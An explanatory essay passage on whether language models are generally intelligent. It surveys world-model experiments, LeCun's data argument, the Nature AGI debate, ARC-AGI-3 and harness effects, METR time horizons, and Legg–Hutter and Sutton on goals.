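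Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal moves is weak evidence that a system has a good map. In one of their examples, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that ignored the board and chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore used a harder test. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the same onward routes should be possible after both. A network with a perfect map would score 1. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50.

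Detours showed why this mattered:

| Chance of a random detour at each turn | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The size of the training set suggests that a typical shortest route had about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly 32% of trips would include at least one. The first network's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was apparently enough to make it fail in most cases.

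The network trained on random routes handled detours much better, but the researchers still judged its map incoherent. When they reconstructed the streets implied by its directions, some ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined this network's activations in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) and disagreed. They inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a move and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct intersection's pattern grew most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%.

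According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network had a good map but sometimes failed to track its position on it. Its training trips started nine moves from the destination, while half of the trips used to reconstruct its map started at least 32 moves away. On long trips, the signal for the current position weakened, and the network could confuse it with the signal for another intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the probability of illegal moves fell considerably.

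This is a good reason not to infer from bad directions that a network has a bad map. But it doesn't account for the other network's failure after a few detours. The difference between the two networks suggests that training data matters a great deal. Vafa and colleagues found the same with Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced it to make unusual moves, while one trained on random games made hardly any mistakes. People's writing probably falls between these two kinds of data, since guides to moving house describe how to do it well, but online forums are full of accounts of it going wrong.

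The researchers also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fully determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 on the equivalent of the intersection test.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why with a law of gravitation. The force between a planet and the sun is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

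In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further on forces and used a program to find a formula that matched the forces it predicted. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance.

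In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to how the earlier team represented space. That team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so the network would learn to cope with its own small errors.

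They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With only two, its activations represented the force almost exactly (R² about 0.999). Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. With 100 positions, the network represented the force less accurately (R² about 0.9) but the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998).

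The version that learned ellipses also made better long-range predictions. Training on prediction had favoured Kepler's description over Newton's explanation because the description predicted those data better. A language model might similarly learn whatever is most useful for predicting text, even if a deeper account exists. But it has an advantage over these networks because its training text includes physics books that state Newton's law.

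### Words for the senses and the body

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models rate about 4,442 concepts. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Some questions were about qualities such as how pleasant something is, while others asked how strongly people experience it through each sense, or how much they use a particular part of the body. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, according to PolyU, the university that led the study.

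The models agreed with people most on qualities that don't involve the senses or movement, less on the senses, and least on movement. We would expect this if text describes some parts of life better than others. People often write that funerals are sad, but rarely mention how much they use their legs to lift a box.

These ratings measure something narrower than competence. A model may misjudge how much people use their torsos when carrying a sofa and still give good advice about carrying one. The study suggests that models trained on text lack part of what people know about words, but it is weaker evidence that they can't reason about the physical world.

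### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, has made the best-known case that this gap matters for general intelligence. In *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun (2022) argue that a system trained only on words will never reach a human level of understanding. In their view, language captures only a small part of human knowledge, and speakers leave out what they expect listeners to know. Winograd and Flores had made a similar point about the background of shared practice.

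LeCun thinks that machines should learn how the world works from video and action rather than from text. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company pursuing this approach. In September 2026 he still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

He often supports this with a calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. In 2024 LeCun assumed that each carries about 10 bytes per second, and compared the total with the text used to train a large model. In later talks he used a lower figure for the fibres and a larger body of text:

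| | Visual input by age four | Training text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 57.6 million seconds × 20 million bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 58 |
| 2025 | 57.6 million seconds × 2 million bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes = 9 × 10¹³ bytes | 1.3 |

The ratio therefore depends heavily on the assumptions. But even in the later version, a young child has seen as much data as a person could read in hundreds of thousands of years.

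But bytes don't measure useful information. On this calculation, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives as many bytes as one who watches people carry furniture. The sentence "The keys won't be ready until noon" takes up only about 35 bytes, yet movers could watch hours of video of the house without learning that fact. Writers select what they think is worth knowing, whereas a child mostly sees the same room again and again.

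LeCun replies that a learner needs repetition, because it can only learn to predict things that follow a pattern. This is a good answer to the complaint that video is repetitive, since random noise has no repetition and would teach nothing. But it also means that the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn.

In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people process only about 10 bits per second when they read, type or play games. At that rate, a child would process about 72 megabytes in four years of waking life, less than a millionth of LeCun's lower figure. This probably understates what children learn, because it measures what people act on rather than everything they absorb. Children blind from birth also complicate the comparison, because they receive none of the visual data LeCun counts, yet many learn to talk and reason as well as other children. LeCun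 could answer that they learn from touch and hearing, but he would then need to count data from those senses too.

His argument is more persuasive without the byte count. Long before they can read, children learn that unsupported objects fall, so people clearly don't get this knowledge from text. This doesn't settle whether a machine could learn it from far more text than any child will ever read.

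### Learning from images and action

Training on images connects a system's words to something other than words, so Bender and Koller's argument no longer applies directly. Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training agreed more closely with people on visual qualities. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* tested whether models trained on both images and text pick up sensory details that a sentence implies without stating, such as a steak being red at the butcher's but brown on a plate. The models did so for some features, including colour.

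A system that acts and observes the results can learn more about things a photograph doesn't show, such as how heavy a wardrobe is or what happens if someone lets go of one end. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, first learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting hidden parts of it, as abstract summaries rather than pixel by pixel. The team then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the results of a robot arm's movements.

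The user gives the system a picture of the desired result. The program generates several sequences of movements, predicts the outcome of each and carries out the beginning of the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture. It then observes the scene again and repeats the process. Meta reported that the system successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65–80% of the time in laboratories where it had not been trained.

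Other robots have benefited from what models learn from the internet. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model trained on web text and images and training it further on robot data to output movements. RT-2 succeeded at 62% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 32% for an earlier robot model without the web training. It could also follow instructions that the robot data didn't cover. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, using what it had learned from web text and images.

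Agents that write software also learn by acting. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains them on what their code does when it runs, information that Bender and Koller's imagined Java model is not given. Computers can easily check millions of programs this way, but millions of attempts to get a wardrobe down a staircase would be harder to check.

It remains unclear whether a system needs images and action to understand the physical world or just learns faster with them. To find out, researchers could train two models of the same size with the same amount of computing, one on text alone and the other on text, video and action. They could then test both models on physical problems that neither had practised. Leading developers now routinely include images in training, so this comparison may never happen at full scale.

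## How far does competence learned from language extend?

The leading assistants have learned from images, human ratings and checked results as well as text, so their abilities are only partly evidence of what can be learned from language. We first consider how general their competence is, and then where it came from. In February 2026 *Nature* published an exchange on the first question.

### The exchange in *Nature*

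Chen and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence means having enough breadth, or ability in many fields, and enough depth, or strong performance within them. Individual people set the standard for "enough", and nobody is good at everything.
2. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines the same way.
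3. Leading language models converse well and solve expert problems in many fields. They therefore meet all but the top tier of evidence, revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any person meets either.
4. Therefore these models have general intelligence.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their letter to *Nature*, disagree:

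1. General intelligence means flexible and reliable competence in many situations, including new ones.
2. Benchmark scores are weak evidence of this. Developers can train a model for a test, and a model that scores well may fail when circumstances change slightly.
3. Systems that work differently can give the same answers, so a humanlike answer doesn't show that a model has the abilities a person would need to produce it.
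4. Therefore neither high scores nor humanlike answers establish general intelligence.

In support of their third premise, Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention pigeons that psychologists trained in the 1960s to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't. The birds could also sort new photographs, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

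Whether models fail in unfamiliar situations is a factual question, and the point about different processes is partly factual too. If a model's processes make it fail where a person would succeed, as in the news study, testers can find those failures. If the processes never caused such failures, the two sides would disagree only about whether to call the result intelligence, as people do about Block's lookup table.

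Other disagreements are mostly about how to define general intelligence, and could remain even if people agreed on everything a model can do. Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence doesn't require a body, citing Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis didn't make him less intelligent. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story objects that their own definition requires the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, which he thinks include controlling one's movements. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", as if the two were the same. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers a definition that requires employers to prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and says that AI clearly hasn't met it.

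### Should we judge machines as we judge people?

In another comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the second premise of Chen and colleagues' argument, though it sounds fair. He compares judging a system by its answers to buying fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that something is an apple, but it wouldn't be if manufacturers had spent years making convincing imitations. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and this justifies conclusions about what else the person can do.

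Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*. He argues that language models do what they do because developers optimised them to predict tokens, and that this explanation is sufficient without adding intelligence. But the training goal only explains why a model has useful abilities, not how they work. The model that added 36 and 59 by two paths at once was also first trained to predict tokens, and researchers had to look inside it to find those paths. Vannacci's standard would also rule out intelligence in any machine whose behaviour we could fully explain, however capable it was.

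Maudlin's objection is stronger because it makes a testable prediction. A person who can solve calculus problems can nearly always remember what you said yesterday. If Maudlin is right, a machine may have one of these abilities without the other, and its good performance in one field will be weaker evidence of ability in others than a person's would be.

### Breadth

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without using what psychologists know about testing it. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks, Marcus and many others, is an exception. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which of people's test scores tend to rise and fall together.

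The researchers adapted human tests for each of ten broad abilities and gave every ability 10 points, so a score of 100 would mean matching a well-educated adult in all of them:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
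| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around flights and a friend's dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall an address the user gave earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 4 | 4 |
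| Visual processing | find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | do simple sums quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 for everything else. It scored zero for long-term memory storage, avoiding invented facts, and visual reasoning. The scores are uneven, as Maudlin's argument predicts, so someone who judged GPT-5 by its mathematics would badly overestimate its memory.

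The total is harder to interpret than the profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the theory behind the list was developed independently, but the AI researchers chose the weights. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and his co-authors also dropped six of the original theory's sixteen broad abilities, all of them physical or sensory. If all sixteen counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on the missing six, its total would be 570 out of 1,600, or about 36%.

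By this definition GPT-5 isn't an AGI, because it doesn't match a well-educated adult in every area. But a person with severe amnesia can still be generally intelligent. David Duffy makes a similar point on Daily Nous, comparing chatbots' poor recall of earlier conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. The disagreement is again about the definition, since nobody disputes the memory problem.

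GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed these scores a year later. A test of on-the-spot reasoning provides more recent evidence.

### Novelty

Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly object that benchmarks reward familiarity. François Chollet, who views intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, designed the ARC-AGI tests to prevent this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version, a set of 135 small video games that his foundation, ARC Prize, released in March 2026.

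Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable pictures, so knowledge from books shouldn't help much. They also keep 110 of the games private.

The score depends on how few actions the machine needs. If a reference human completed a level in *h* actions and the machine took *a* actions, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for the level, with a small bonus for beating the human. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. A machine that equals the human on levels one and three, takes twice as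 many actions on level two and gets stuck on level four scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15, or 30%.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

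When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By the end of July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Opus 5. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

### Why Astra also scored 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a second result for Astra, 99.9%, on the same private games. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game and determines what the model can remember.

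ARC Prize's standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after each move, except for what the model writes in its notes. OpenAI found in July that the harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold only about the last 40 pictures. A person under these conditions would have to work out the game again at every turn from a short list of notes.

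The second harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. When the record gets too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far above its best result with the standard harness. At that setting there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so the summaries probably account for much of the improvement.

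The title of TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the point. With the same two features switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, up from 13.3%. Better memory therefore can't explain Astra's 99.9% by itself, and Astra must also have been much better at the games. But TNW is right that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, when the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7%.

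ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. In its early tests, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0% to 97%, but left it at 0% on a third game. The researchers had supplied some of the intelligence. That objection doesn't apply to a general memory feature that contains no advice about the games. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the one with memory better shows what Astra can do with the kind of memory OpenAI provides in its products.

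### How much the games show

With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even when the machines won. The result is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat solutions from their training data.

It is weaker evidence that Astra can cope with any unfamiliar problem, because developers may have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with its two earlier tests, because Gemini 3 correctly used their colour code in its reasoning without being told it. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's improvement, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* lists reinforcement learning and specially prepared data as plausible factors. The private games were designed to differ from the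 public ones, so such training would have had to teach something fairly general.

The games are also much tidier than most problems people face. The same action always has the same effect, and every level has a definite solution. For these reasons, ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Astra's progress was also uneven. TNW reports that Astra matched the overall score of the model it replaced in Artificial Analysis' tests at launch, but did worse at customer support for a bank.

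### Duration

Small mistakes have more time to accumulate in a long task, such as planning a house move, than in a short one, such as solving a puzzle. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a "time horizon" to measure how long a task a model can complete. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

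Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in 2025. They timed skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which ranged from a few seconds to many hours. They then ran each model on the same tasks and fitted a curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the model has a 77% chance of success at a 15-minute task and a 23% chance at a four-hour one. It succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of about 12 minutes, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can rely on the model to do an hour's work unsupervised.

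METR measured a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025. In May 2026 it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

METR has few tasks that long, which is a problem because locating the point at which a model fails half the time requires tasks on both sides of it. Suppose the ten longest tasks each take 16 hours and a model completes eight of them. With the same slope as before, the formula puts the model's horizon at 79 hours. If it had completed seven, the estimate would be 43 hours. A single task would change the estimate by 36 hours, and both estimates would be far longer than any task METR had tested.

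Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that language models struggle with long tasks. That claim is now hard to defend for software, but METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can usually check. A house move has neither, and it involves other people who change their plans. The banking tests also involve such people, and the best agents still fail those tests nearly half the time.

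### Where the competence came from

Researchers can find out what language contributed by comparing a model before and after post-training. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the two versions on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. Pretraining therefore gave the model nearly all the ability it needed for these questions, and post-training mostly made that ability easier to use.

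Competition mathematics gives a very different result. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model it had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, starting directly from a base model. During training, its success rate on the AIME, an American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Reinforcement learning may not have taught the model new mathematics, because the base model may already have been able to solve the same problems, but only rarely. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had hundreds. Most of the improvement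 from reinforcement learning seemed to come from choosing good methods more often.

Researchers at Nvidia then trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. It solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt. Reinforcement learning can therefore add abilities as well as bring out existing ones, though how much it adds seems to depend on how long and varied the training is.

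The older ARC tests also suggest that pretraining isn't enough for new problems. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the base models of early 2026 did poorly on the first version, which consists of short visual puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scores 97.5% on that version, but it also reasons at length before it answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning.

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 across the ten abilities. Vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing, accounted for 10 of those points, and mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning accounted for another 13. Given DeepSeek's results, reinforcement learning probably contributed a good deal to the gains in mathematics and reasoning, but OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to show how much.

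Tools and memory add abilities without changing the model, as Astra's two scores show. In another set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go.

It is harder to say whether Astra's success at the games counts as competence learned from language. The games contain no words, but the harness gives the model each picture as text. Astra kept track of the games in a shorthand it made up as it played, with notes such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It most likely learned to write such notes from code and mathematics in its training text. If so, skills learned from language helped it solve problems that were not about language, but other training probably taught it to use those skills efficiently.

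### What still lags

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can learn the rules of a game from the current conversation, but once it no longer has access to that conversation, it has to learn them again. Developers get around this by saving notes and showing them to the model later. For example, an assistant might save a note that the piano won't fit through the front door, and warn the removal firm a week later.

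Notes work well for facts like this but less well for skill. An experienced mover has learned from hundreds of staircases how to judge a tight corner, and probably couldn't write most of it down. To learn in a similar way, a model would have to change its weights as it worked. Developers can do this by further training, but that can damage abilities the model already had.

Critics also say that language models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. That is a fair answer if intelligence means what a system can do now, but not if it means how efficiently it learns, as Chollet thinks. Astra complicates the criticism, since it learned new games from fewer actions than most people. It learned very slowly during training and then quickly within each game, but by default it doesn't keep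 what it learns in a game.

Models also still make things up. TNW reports that Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' knowledge test was 51%, down from 92%. This means that, of the questions Astra didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 51% instead of abstaining. Chen and colleagues point out that human memory is unreliable too. But this weakness can matter more than the number of correct answers, because someone planning a move needs to know which parts of the plan are guesses.

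Another gap is physical work, which tests like these don't measure. The robots in Meta's experiments sometimes failed at simple lifting and placing, which is much easier than moving a wardrobe. This gap matters to employers who need physical work done, even if general intelligence is defined as purely mental.

### What researchers expected

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them AI researchers. In the survey, 76% said scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. LeCun still holds a similar view of language models.

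When the survey came out, models that can reason at length had only just appeared, and the longest time horizon METR had measured was about an hour. The respondents didn't yet know how quickly a model could improve at unfamiliar games. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, still says there isn't enough evidence to call Astra AGI, but his foundation describes it as a step change.

The results so far mostly support the 76% if by "current approaches" they meant training larger models to predict more text, because much of the later progress in reasoning came from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer before answering. If they meant language models in general, including those with these additions, their doubts look weaker than they did in 2025.

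## Does general intelligence require goals?

In nearly every test of competence, somebody else supplies the goal and the system only has to reach it. Even in ARC-AGI-3, where players have to work out what counts as winning, the designers chose the goal beforehand. Some researchers think a system without goals of its own can't be generally intelligent, however well it does on such tests. Others think intelligence and autonomy are separate. Evidence about particular models can't settle this, because the two sides disagree partly about what "intelligence" means.

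### Intelligence as earning reward

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In its model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and a correct guess earns a reward. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player would change its guess if they turned out to be biased.

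Their formula adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The sum Σ runs over all the environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only admit environments in which the total can't exceed 1.
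- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

Suppose there were only two environments, and in both the agent pressed a button marked "up" or "down" each round. The first, Steady, rewards the agent whenever it presses up. The second, Switch, is adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's examples. It rewards the first press and then every press that differs from the one before. In both, the reward is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. If the shortest program for Steady were 3 bits long and the one for Switch were 5, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32.

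| Agent | Reward in Steady | Reward in Switch | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses up | 1 | 0.5 | 0.141 |
| Always alternates, starting with up | 0.67 | 1 | 0.115 |
| Presses up twice, then adapts | 1 | 0.75 | 0.148 |
| Presses up, then down, then adapts | 0.75 | 1 | 0.125 |

The third agent scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0.75, or about 0.148. It ranks first because it starts by acting as if it is in the simpler environment and changes its behaviour if the second press isn't rewarded. The fourth agent also learns, but it starts by acting as if it is in the more complex environment. The weights therefore favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

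*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. With equal weights, the two learners in the toy case would tie but still beat the two agents that never adapt.

The real measure covers infinitely many environments, and no program can calculate K exactly for all of them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. But the definition still implies that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, because it excelled in one fairly complex environment and could do nothing in the others.

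### Where the goal comes from

The definition requires an agent to pursue goals but not to choose them. The agent in this framework always tries to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. If Steady rewarded pressing down instead, the third agent could easily be redesigned to try down first, but it could not choose which button was rewarded.

Legg and Hutter considered different ways of giving an agent its goal. People can explain a goal in words, but Legg and Hutter couldn't assume that every machine would understand language, so they used reward, as a trainer does with a dog. A user can give a language model a goal by typing it, for example that she needs to be in Bristol by the end of the month.

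The environment also acts first, and the agent then replies. An assistant that acts only when someone sends it a message would therefore not score lower on this measure, as long as it responded well.

It would need to look ahead, though. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then earn a larger one by sliding down. Resting for the first two rounds earns about 0.05 in total, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent that only considers the next reward will stay at the bottom.

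Legg and Hutter concede that something without any objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense". They set this case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical effect. That is true of a machine that never responds to anything, but less clearly true of one that answers questions, because its answers reveal its ability even if it does nothing else.

### Sutton's argument

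Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that language models lack something essential. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, he says that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition he takes from the AI pioneer John McCarthy.
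2. A real goal is about changing the world. Predicting text isn't one, because "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."
3. Without a goal, there is no right or wrong thing to say, so a language model can't learn from the results of what it says.
4. Language models therefore mimic intelligent people without being intelligent themselves.

When Patel points out that models have won gold medals at the mathematics olympiad, Sutton grants that those models have in some way been given the goal of finding a proof. He says mathematics is different because a system can calculate the consequences of its assumptions, but has to learn from experience what happens in the physical world.

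This concession limits the argument. If a developer can give a model the goal of finding a proof, training on text doesn't prevent it from pursuing goals later. A developer could also reward it for making software work, which depends on what happens when the program runs. Sutton can still object to a model that has only learned to predict text, but most assistants have had further training.

Predicted tokens also affect the world when they trigger an agent's actions, such as booking a van, though the model might still have no goal beyond continuing the text plausibly. Sutton's second step is therefore about what training rewards. It doesn't prove that the resulting system never steers towards an outcome.

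In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, answers a different part of Sutton's case. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". A baby zebra can run within a few dozen minutes of birth because evolution has already prepared its brain. It couldn't learn this by moving its muscles at random. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they use internet text to prepare a network and then apply reinforcement learning. Karpathy also mentions in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to what it reads in a conversation, and thinks Sutton didn't fully respond to this point in the interview.

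Sutton would reply that human knowledge can hold a system back. Karpathy gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games and beat AlphaGo, which had started with them. He doubts that this applies to the real world, because Go is a simple, closed environment. They disagree mostly about how a system should begin to learn, and even if Karpathy is right about that, it would not show that intelligence is possible without goals.

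A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* notes that McCarthy's definition doesn't specify whose goals an intelligent system has to achieve, and finds an intelligent servant conceivable. The reader adds that bacteria look for food and avoid hazards without being intelligent, so having goals isn't enough to make something intelligent.

Sutton's own research programme allows for an agent whose aims come from its user. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver of Google DeepMind argue that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and the results. They suggest that a user could set a broad aim, such as getting fitter, and the system would translate it into rewards based on measurements like heart rate and sleep. The agent would then discover for itself how to improve those measurements.

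Sutton also now seems to think language models have some intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, which introduces a later interview, reports his view that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a system without goals isn't intelligent at all, unless he thinks today's models have goals.

### The oracle

In their *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form independent goals or act without a prompt. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They argue that such an oracle could be intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require autonomy, even though people normally have both.

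Quattrociocchi and colleagues list autonomous goal-directed behaviour among the original standards for artificial general intelligence. They object that language models "lack persistent goals" and need people to formulate their tasks, evaluate the results and correct mistakes. Legg and Hutter's definition, which they cite, supports only part of this objection. In that framework, the environment sets the task and evaluates the agent by sending rewards, but the agent must correct its own behaviour, so needing people for that would be a weakness.

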